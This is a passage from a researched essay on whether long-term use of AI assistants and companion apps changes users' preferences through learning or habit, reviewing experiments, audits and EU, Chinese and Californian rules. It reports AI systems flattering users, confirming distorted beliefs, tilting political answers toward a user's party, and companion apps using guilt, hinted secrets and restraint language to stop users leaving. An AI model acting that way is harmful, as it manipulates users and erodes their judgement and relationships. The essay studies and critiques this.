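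### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

Shi and colleagues ran two shorter experiments on the same question. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Each then had a five-minute text chat with one or the other, assigned at random regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI over a human stranger to discuss their next emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

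The counts in the paper suggest that chatting with a human stranger changed people's preferences more than chatting with an AI did. About 68% of the people who got an AI had preferred one before the chat, and that share rose by only about two points. Among the people who got a human, about 62% had preferred an AI, and that share fell by almost 17 points. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly between the two measurements, but it suggests that a short conversation with another person can move preferences back towards people.

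One reason may be that people had misjudged strangers. Fear of judgement was one of the two beliefs that best predicted who wanted an AI. After the chat, people rated their human partner as 1.23 points less judgemental, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. Shi and colleagues suggest that an assistant could encourage users to contact other people when a conversation turns emotional, and this result makes that advice look promising.

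People had misjudged the AI as well. After talking to it, they rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected and found it less judgemental. This was true even of those who had asked for a human. On the face of it, they revised their opinion after trying the AI, which is how people learn about a restaurant or a dentist.

However, five minutes was only long enough for participants to learn how it feels to confide in a chatbot, not whether doing so for a year would get them better advice or leave them with fewer friends. They also rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen an AI beforehand, although a language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI.

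### How to tell learning from habit

Shi and colleagues report changes in belief only for the short experiments, so the 28-day shift could come from learning, habit or both. A longer trial could distinguish learning from habit by measuring beliefs every week, recording whom people actually contact, and randomly varying a few things. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| What the researchers vary | If users have learned that the assistant is better | If users have formed a habit |
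|---|---|---|
| Some users see good evidence that its advice turns out no better than a friend's | They use it less | They change their minds but keep opening the app |
| Some users lose the daily reminder and the icon on the home screen | They go and look for it | They use it less without changing their opinion |
| Some users have the same total conversation time in four long sessions instead of 28 short ones | Their preference shifts about as much | Their preference shifts less |

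The trial would also need a group without AI and, given how much a stranger changed people's minds in five minutes, a group that talked to a person every day. The result is likely to be mixed, because a preference can start as learning and continue as habit. The woman in the six-month example may have learned in March that the assistant gave good advice about her colleague, and by July be asking it about her partner without having checked whether it gives good advice about him or her.

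### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to get more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer taste good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether AI can separate them. They adjusted the internal activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to create five versions, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, disclosed things about themselves and claimed to have feelings and experiences. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

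In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to enjoy the relationship-avoiding ones more. Tiring of the relationship-seeking versions is habituation in the narrower sense psychologists use.

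Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week, people felt sadder that their conversations were over, and the sadness increased slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the cold ones. In a separate group who had only one session, the version made no clear difference to that likelihood a month later, so repetition seems to matter.

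This is hard to explain as people learning that the warm versions were more useful, because they rated them no more helpful than the cold ones. The warm versions also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, which is consistent with the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues.

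"Wanting" may be too strong a word for what the study measured, though. The main measure was a single question about feeling sad that the week's conversations had finished, and people are often sad when something ends even if they don't crave more of it. The rise also came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a signal of dependency. About a quarter of people would fall into that group if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random, so the comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

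### A year with a companion, and dependence on a general assistant

Longer studies exist, but they are observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who had used the app more intensively at the start were using it more intensively a year later, as well as using it more for companionship and telling it more about themselves. Among the 331 who still used it, the number who described it in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

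Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. But people who were using the app intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Each standard deviation of intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation less of that time went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. The effect through time with others is therefore tiny, roughly 0.02 standard deviations (0.17 × 0.14).

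Zhang and colleagues interpret this as AI displacing human contact, but losing human contact could equally lead people to use AI. They measured app use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so someone might have turned to the app after their friends moved away. Nearly two thirds of the original users also didn't answer the second survey.

Dependence on a general assistant may look different. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 about general-purpose chatbots, and 74 said they felt dependent. Yet these 74 did not score as dependent on existing scales, many of which borrow from addiction research. Participants described dependence as combining constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing over tasks, and they worried that their abilities were declining. The typical dependent user did not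 report using chatbots to manage feelings. For the woman in the six-month example, the first sign of dependence might be losing the ability to write a difficult email herself, well before she feels any attachment.

### Agreement and the wish to return

As in the Oxford study of friendlier models, warmer versions also agreed with users more. When Kirk and colleagues tested a slightly wider range of versions for sycophancy, scores rose from 37% in the coldest to 89% in the warmest. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how such agreement affects people discussing their conflicts with others. After talking to a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated that model more highly and were more willing to use it again.

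In these experiments, the same answers damaged people's judgement and made them want to return, two effects that other studies measure separately. The model did this without arguing for a view of its own. A user who hears that she is right about her partner may mistakenly feel that her opinion has survived a test.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real use. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and a group called ACS, had language models classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, they mainly rated each conversation's potential for three kinds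 of distortion:

- reality distortion, as when the assistant confirms a user's belief that colleagues are secretly watching him
- value judgement distortion, as when a user lets the assistant decide whether her partner is a bad person
- action distortion, as when a user sends a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than one in 10,000. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had potential for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The potential also rose with the researchers' ratings of how much users treated the assistant as an authority, were attached to it, depended on it, and were personally vulnerable.

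Signs that this potential had become real were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message the assistant drafted and later wrote that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message don't always come back to tell the assistant.

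In most of the affected conversations, users asked the assistant whether they were wrong or what they should say, and they seldom objected to the answer. This suggests that the assistant wasn't imposing its will, though the answers may still have been unsound. The requests also don't show that the assistant created the habit of asking. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether anyone delegated more over time.

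In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. But different people may have started rating their conversations, or users may have become more comfortable revealing their troubles. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

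Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. Where there were signs of actual harm, people who had acted against their values gave low ratings, while people who had apparently adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average. Someone can regret sending a message after seeing its effects, but a person who still holds a false belief doesn't know there is anything to regret. A developer who relies on ratings will therefore learn about harms such as a bad break-up message but miss those such as belief in an imaginary conspiracy.

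The ratings don't prove that users preferred the distortion itself, since they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classification is also approximate. More than 95% of the model's labels were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so a case labeled "moderate" could often be mild.

### Guilt at the goodbye

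Companion apps are the clearest case of software shaping conduct through cues and rewards. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user in six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with one of six emotional tactics. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt about leaving so soon. Others hinted at a secret or offered a selfie, and some used the language of physical restraint.

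In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That may still be only a few messages, because the people in the comparison had also just said they were leaving and presumably did little more. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Many also saw the tactics as manipulative and became more inclined to quit the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

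The user's goodbye is the cue, and the app controls what follows it. The app can reward staying with a promised selfie or use guilt to make leaving unpleasant. Using guilt this way is manipulation if manipulation is defined as pressure. It doesn't easily count as manipulation on the hidden-influence account, as in the case of Janice's father, because the guilt trip is in plain view.

Behaviour modification also has to be deliberate, and the audit can't establish that. De Freitas and colleagues point out that these apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and purchases, so their makers have a reason to delay users who try to leave. But a model could also have learned clingy replies from romantic fiction, or from training that rewarded longer chats. Users' extra activity after saying goodbye doesn't show that anyone came to prefer the app, and the stronger inclination to quit suggests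 some people came to prefer it less.

De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps over assistants such as ChatGPT because companion apps openly sell an emotional relationship. People who have just had an assistant redraft an email are also less likely to say goodbye, which leaves fewer chances to use the tactic. Even on the three chatbots whose records the researchers checked, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, though farewells were much more common in long conversations.

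The gap between companions and general assistants is narrower in other respects. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, a third of British adults had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, most of them through a general-purpose assistant. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. On their scale, where 0 is unmodified Llama and 1 is the warmest version in the trial, the typical 2025 model scored about 0.3. People liked the version at 0.5 best and became most attached to it.

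General assistants can therefore encourage attachment through ordinary warmth, without guilt trips. In the six-month example, the assistant was pleasant, available at midnight, and never tried to stop the woman from leaving. This may be a better way to bring someone back than making her angry when she tries to leave. Researchers could test whether general assistants also pressure users to stay by repeating the audit on them. The method is simple: say goodbye 1,200 times and read the replies.

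## What would mutual learning require, and has it been observed?

Most of the evidence that long-term use of AI assistants changes people's preferences concerns attachment, dependence or bad judgement. Those who see this as mutual learning reply that people have always changed along with their tools, often for the better.

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses "digital creationism" to mean the belief that engineers deliberately design technology from the top down. In *The Coevolution* (Rorotoko, 2020), a summary of his book of the same name, Lee borrows an argument about Breton fishing boats from the French philosopher Alain. Builders copy the boats that come back, and bad boats sink before anyone copies them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee thinks digital technology develops in much the same way. Facebook changes its users and designers, who then change Facebook,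 and teenagers may have shaped it more than its engineers did.

Lee's best example of people learning from machines is programming. In FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, he says that software tools teach programmers to write code. He says he is far more productive than he was ten years earlier because the tools guide his thinking. Some of the resulting code goes into new tools, which guide other programmers. He calls the relationship "asymmetric but symbiotic", like the one between people and their gut bacteria, and compares its harms to illnesses rather than to a war with an alien species.

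But coevolution doesn't require anyone to learn anything. Lee says software succeeds less through technical excellence than through its ability to "go viral", and a flattering assistant could spread that way. Lee gives good reasons to doubt that developers control everything, but much weaker reasons to expect the changes to benefit users.

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. They object that researchers often treat alignment as a one-way process with a fixed target, and propose combining "aligning AI to humans" with "aligning humans to AI". The second phrase covers helping people to understand, critique and collaborate with AI as well as adapt to it. Critique is the important part, because someone who adapts to an assistant without being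 able to criticise it may only have got used to it.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal about individual relationships. Kirk and colleagues ask how an AI system should behave within the social and psychological system it forms with its user, where preferences evolve through mutual influence. They criticise conventional alignment research for assuming that a person's goals are stable and independent of the AI. They don't assume that this influence is good, and they open with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and felt "emotionally hijacked". They want AI to support people's basic psychological needs instead of exploiting them.

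Kirk and colleagues also argue that the user's perception makes a relationship with an AI significant, and that it hardly matters whether the AI reciprocates. That may be right about relationships, but mutual learning requires the assistant to improve its understanding too.

### Four conditions for mutual learning

None of these writers offers a test for mutual learning, but their accounts suggest four conditions that researchers could check:

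- **Both sides update.** The user and the assistant each act differently later because of what happened between them.
- **The updates track reasons or evidence.** If the evidence had pointed the other way, the change would have gone the other way too, even if that pleased the user less.
- **Each can correct the other.** The user can find and fix the assistant's mistakes, and the assistant tells the user when she seems to be wrong.
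- **The person keeps the gain.** She still knows or can do more after the assistant is gone.

Coevolution in Lee's sense requires only the first of these. If an assistant learns to flatter and the user learns to enjoy it, both have changed, but neither has learned much about the user's problems.

Failing the last condition doesn't make an assistant harmful, because a tool can be useful without teaching its user anything. Glasses are useful even though the wearer sees no better without them, and a person can sensibly let a calculator do her long division. The condition matters here because, on the mutual reading, the woman in the six-month example knows more than she did in January. If so, she should still know it after a month without the app.

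### What does the assistant learn?

When the woman tells the assistant to cut the apologies, the memory feature stores a note. Retraining draws on so many users that her corrections alone have almost no effect, and the new version may suit other people better than it suits her.

Neither process guarantees that the assistant understands her better. Suppose she misses a deadline and asks for an email to the client. An assistant that had only stored her instruction to apologise less would write it without an apology, but one that understood she objected to apologising for things that weren't her fault would probably include one. Researchers could test for understanding by giving an assistant many new cases like this and comparing its choices with what the user says she wants after thinking each case over.

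An audit by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that memory can change an assistant's answers without any obvious gain in understanding. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each participant's account received the same political questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), and were not told which answers had used memory.

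With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. They were at least a point closer to that party than the answer without memory 19% of the time, at least a point further away 14% of the time, and less than a point different otherwise. The lean was statistically clear for the two parties combined but not for Republicans alone, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the lean came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

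The researchers never told ChatGPT which party anyone supported, though it may have inferred this from earlier chats. Its adaptation to users is not the same as learning what they needed to know. One could defend some of the adaptation, since a voter who has often asked about childcare may want to hear about the candidates' childcare plans, and a good adviser would mention them. That defence works better for voting advice, where the answers Democrats received shifted most. It is weaker for local news, where the answers Republicans received shifted most, because what happened at a rally doesn't depend on who asks.

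The lean also makes correction slightly less likely, because an answer that emphasises what a user's own side would emphasise gives her fewer reasons to reconsider. The effect was small, and the audit measured answers rather than changes in users' beliefs. But if an assistant uses what it has learned about a user to agree with her a little more, that knowledge has not helped her to learn.

### What does the person keep?

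The obvious way to test what people have learned from an assistant is to take it away. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. Then they took an exam without any help.

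During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than those with books and notes, and students with the hint version scored 127% better. In the exam, the ordinary-chatbot group did 17% worse than the group with books, while the hint group did about the same. So the hints prevented the drop in exam scores but produced no clear lasting gain. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

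Adults learning at work can have the same trouble. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did better than people who had the assistant write the code. But they chose their own approaches, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

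The results for writing are more encouraging. In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better ones without it than people who had practised alone. Just seeing an AI-written example helped about as much. The results may differ from those for mathematics because people can learn how to write a letter by reading a finished one, but learn little about how to solve an equation by seeing its answer. These findings also suggest that the woman in the six-month example, who has read dozens of competent drafts, could have become better at writing difficult emails herself.

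These trials cover at most a few practice sessions. Evidence over months comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in workload or in who came to the clinics could explain part of the drop. But the drop is what one would expect if doctors had come to rely on the AI to spot growths.

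### Learning from game engines

Games provide the best evidence that people can learn from a machine and keep what they learn. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. After the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016, the professionals played better and made more moves that nobody had tried before. Players can't consult a program during a tournament game, so they had to remember anything they had learned from one.

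The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw an engine. An AI program also judged the quality of the moves, so players who imitated AI would look better partly for that reason. A smaller experiment tested players' understanding more directly. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from DeepMind's program AlphaZero and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions that used the same ideas, but there was no control group, so practice may have contributed.

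Unlike the mathematics students, professional players usually choose their own move before they study the engine's. They also find out whether they won, and they have to play again without help. Any assistant could reproduce the first habit by asking the user to write her own draft before it offers one.

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that researchers have seldom given people such a chance to learn. They re-examined 74 studies of people making decisions with AI. An earlier analysis of these studies had found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The typical study gave people a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answers.

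When the AI explained its advice but people got no feedback, the human-AI pair did about 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. With both explanations and feedback, the pair did about 0.30 better. An explanation can make bad advice sound convincing, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust. The positive result is tentative because its margin of error includes zero and no study had varied feedback at random. Berger and colleagues also measured how people performed with the AI, not how skilled they were after it was gone.

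Their argument still suggests that the woman can learn much more about the assistant's advice on emails than about its advice on her partner. Her colleague replies to an email within a day, and she finds out whether the advice worked. If she moves in with her partner, she may wait years to find out, and she will never know how the alternative would have gone.

The game engines fail a different condition. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and although the grandmasters learned from it, nothing in their experiment changed it.

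### Systems designed to adapt in both directions

Some researchers have tried to build systems in which both partners adapt. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) criticise training on human feedback for treating the way people think as fixed. In their main task, an AI has to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid but can see only the squares around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a direction or a number. Both can adjust how they communicate, and they share a reward for reaching the goal quickly.

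The most interesting part for the debate about influence is a limit on how far the partner may change. The training objective includes the penalty

$$\lambda_H \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^H \,\|\, \pi^H_0) - \tau_H \right]_+$$

where $\pi^H_0$ is the way the partner behaved at the start and $\pi^H$ is the way it behaves now. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different the two are, and $\tau_H$ is the amount of change that the designers allow for free. The symbol $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ means that negative values count as zero, so the penalty applies only beyond that allowance, with a strength set by $\lambda_H$. A similar penalty limits the AI.

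The pair succeeded in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% when only the AI could adapt. But the "human" partner was another program, which updated its messages according to rules the researchers had written, and each attempt lasted at most 80 steps. The version in which only the AI adapted also lacked several other components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of mutual adaptation. In separate tests that varied the system's settings, the best version succeeded only 15.6% of the time, and Li and Song don't explain in the main text why this is so much lower than the main result. They acknowledge that they haven't tested people or long-term use.

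A limit like theirs would also be hard to apply to a real user. Nobody has a formula for how she behaved in January, and the penalty measures how much she changes, whatever the reason. Good evidence that her job is making her ill might change her behavior enough to reach the limit, while steady flattery might not.

*SIL* (Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues, 2025) tests a robot system that remembers past exchanges and asks for clarification when a command is ambiguous. A person can teach it that "patrol now" means going back and forth between the corridor and the kitchen, give it other jobs, and then use the phrase again. Over 350 episodes, in simulation and with real robots, the system completed 90.4% of tasks, compared with 60.1% for the same language model without memory or adaptation and 61.7% for the system with only its co-adaptation mechanism removed.

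These results are good evidence that the robot learned, and the researchers could check most of it without relying on user satisfaction. In navigation tasks, for example, the robot had to stop within half a metre of the right place. The evidence that the person learned is much weaker. Nwankwo and colleagues report that the "beliefs" of human and robot converged, with a score of about 0.83 out of 1, but they calculated this score using the robot's own estimate of the human's belief, so a robot that confidently misunderstood its user could also score well.

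*NestRL* (2026) included a study of about 15 minutes in which 25 human participants played a cooperative cooking game. A session that short can show whether people and programs coordinate, but not whether anyone is better off months later.

Reciprocal human–machine learning comes closest to meeting the conditions. *Socioduality* (2026) describes work by Te'eni and colleagues (2023) in which experts and a machine-learning model sorted items into categories over several cycles, with each side's feedback informing what the other did next. Both sides changed, and each could correct the other. This doesn't show that the experts would sort better alone. The task was also much narrower than advice about a job or a relationship, where experts might not agree on what a correct answer is.

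Such work seems to be rare. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven, one of which is a theory of coevolution rather than an experiment. Only the AI adapted in eight, only people adapted in twelve, and neither did in the other 23. Only eleven of the 50 looked beyond a single episode. The reviewers chose works to cover the range of methods, so these counts don't estimate how common mutual adaptation is across the field, but they do show how little evidence there is about months of use.

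Moghaddam and Alipour also warn that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the knowledge that made a person worth consulting. If the woman gradually adopts the assistant's view of her colleague, she will be less able to correct it, and the two will agree more while learning less from each other. An assistant could counter this by asking for her view before giving its own. Developers could even train assistants to prevent this loss, since the review includes a system that chooses what kind of help to give based on how much the person learns.

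In one of the review's examples, a factory worker no longer looks up when a robot approaches. The worker may have learned that the robot is safe or may have stopped paying attention, and an observer can't tell which until the robot does something unusual. Researchers could test users of AI assistants for the same difference by adding a few plausible mistakes to the advice, with users' consent, in the first month and again in the sixth. Users who had learned when to trust the assistant should catch more of the mistakes the second time, and users who had only got used to it should catch fewer.

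## Where do laws and developers' own rules draw the line?

Regulators and developers have to decide what assistants may do before anyone has run the trials that could distinguish learning from habit. Their rules therefore rely mostly on things that are easier to check, such as the technique an assistant used, the harm it did, or whether users knew they were talking to a machine. Few of the rules mention preferences, so nearly all of them are hard to apply to a slow change in what someone wants.

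### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission sets out the conditions in its guidelines. The ban covers a system that a company sells, puts into service or uses, but only if all of the following are true:

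- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
- They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

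There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The condition on techniques covers even influence that people notice but can't resist, so a guilt trip like the one Janice's father used could qualify if a chatbot delivered it. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. It adds that a system may also learn them because they raise its score in training on human feedback. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" doesn't count, as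 long as the provider took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 is hard to place on either side of that line. It was a systematic result of training, but much would depend on whether launch checks that did not test for sycophancy count as appropriate precautions.

A distortion of behaviour must be substantial. To judge this, the Commission borrows from consumer law, which only requires an authority to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. When a system tailors its influence to one person, the authority can consider that person instead, which suits assistants with memory.

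The Commission sets a demanding standard for an informed decision, which includes understanding the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. By that standard, the woman in the six-month example never made an informed decision about whom to confide in, because nobody told her what months of use might do. But the Act applies only if a technique *impaired* her ability to decide, and an assistant that leaves her no less informed than before has not done that. The Act also requires a decision that she would not otherwise have taken, and she drifted into confiding in the assistant through dozens of small decisions. A lawyer could point to the night in July when she opened the app instead of calling her friend, but that one choice did her little harm.

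Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time and be invisible at first. Its example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. A fading friendship is much less serious. The number of people affected counts towards significance, but the Commission also wants the effect on each individual to be "material and significant", so a regulator apparently can't treat small losses to many people as one significant harm.

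Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

### Preferences distorted now and behaviour changed later

*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, commenting on the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, proposed that the Act should ban systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences, as well as those that distort behaviour. Preferences and behaviour influence each other, so a system might distort someone's preferences at one time and harmfully change her conduct only much later. A law about behaviour could miss this, because at first there would be no distorted behaviour to find. The final Act still refers only to behaviour.

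Suppose the assistant's praise in March gradually makes the woman value agreement more than frankness. She still calls her friend, and her behaviour that month looks the same as before. In July the friend warns her against a job, but the warning irritates her and she takes the job. An inspector would find no distorted behaviour in March, and in July would find a bad decision that the assistant had said little about.

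The guidelines close part of this gap. They count effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and the harm need not follow quickly or even have happened yet, as long as it is reasonably likely. But the authority would still have to connect the praise in March with the decision in July, and the developer could point to everything else that happened to her in between. The guidelines exclude harm from outside events that the provider could neither foresee nor control.

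Adding preferences to the ban would not solve that problem of proof. It would mainly extend the ban to cases where someone's preferences changed but no harmful conduct followed, and it is doubtful that a law should cover them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* defines preferences to include any conscious or unconscious process that produces a sense of liking or disliking. By that definition, nearly everything people read changes their preferences a little, so regulators would have to rely almost entirely on the words "purposefully" and "materially" to distinguish a manipulative assistant from a novel.

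The critique is stronger as an argument about evidence. A regulator could require developers to follow some groups in their randomised trials for longer and to record more than engagement.

### China's rule on dependence

China regulates dependence directly, through measures on human-like AI interaction services that have been in force since 15 July 2026. The final text (Cyberspace Administration of China, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, in Japanese translation) covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction.

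Article 8 forbids providers from pleasing users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. It also forbids using psychological manipulation or similar methods to lead users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. It is not quite clear whether inducing dependence alone would break the first rule, because the Japanese translation joins dependence and damaged relationships into a single offence, while Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) summarises them as alternatives.

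Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. This addresses the worry about training incentives much more directly than anything in the EU's ban, because it applies to the provider's objective and not only its results. A developer whose training rewards return visits could still argue that it was aiming for usefulness and that dependence was a by-product.

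Other articles are easier to check. Providers must warn users who show signs of excessive dependence that the content comes from AI, and remind all users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep her. That would rule out the guilt trips and hints of secrets that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Providers also need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations.

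A service must undergo a safety assessment at launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, among other occasions. The assessment covers how long people use the service, but Just Security points out that emotional dependence is not a separate category. Providers send the report to provincial regulators, and the measures don't require them to publish it. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even for harm to someone's life or health, so the power to suspend a service matters far more.

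The main uncertainty is which services the rules cover. When the draft came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that their effect would depend on whether they covered only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. The final text exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, but only where they involve no continuing emotional interaction. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), a Chinese journal article, still finds the central concepts poorly defined and recommends a general definition with a list of examples.

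For now, companies have settled the question themselves by shutting down the characters that users had built and leaving their assistants' general features alone. Tencent did this on Yuanbao about two weeks before the deadline, and the companies behind Doubao and Qwen did it around the deadline. Some users had ten days' notice that they would lose a companion of two years or a persona modelled on a dead relative, so in the short run the rule against dependence was hardest on people who were already dependent.

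That solution works badly for the six-month example. The measures exempt the email drafting that the woman began with. If her later questions about her partner count as continuing emotional interaction, the assistant came under the measures partway through the year because of how she used it, even though the product hadn't changed. Just Security describes the same difficulty with a writing assistant that turns into a confidant, and calls it unresolved.

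### California and other American states

American laws mostly let adults decide how close they get to a chatbot. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft with the laws of New York and California, and describes the American approach as treating AI as a neutral tool and intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must give those users some protection from sexual material.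 People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

None of this covers slow preference change. An earlier version of the bill came closer, because it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Skinner studied this kind of behaviour modification. Legislators removed the provision before passing the bill.

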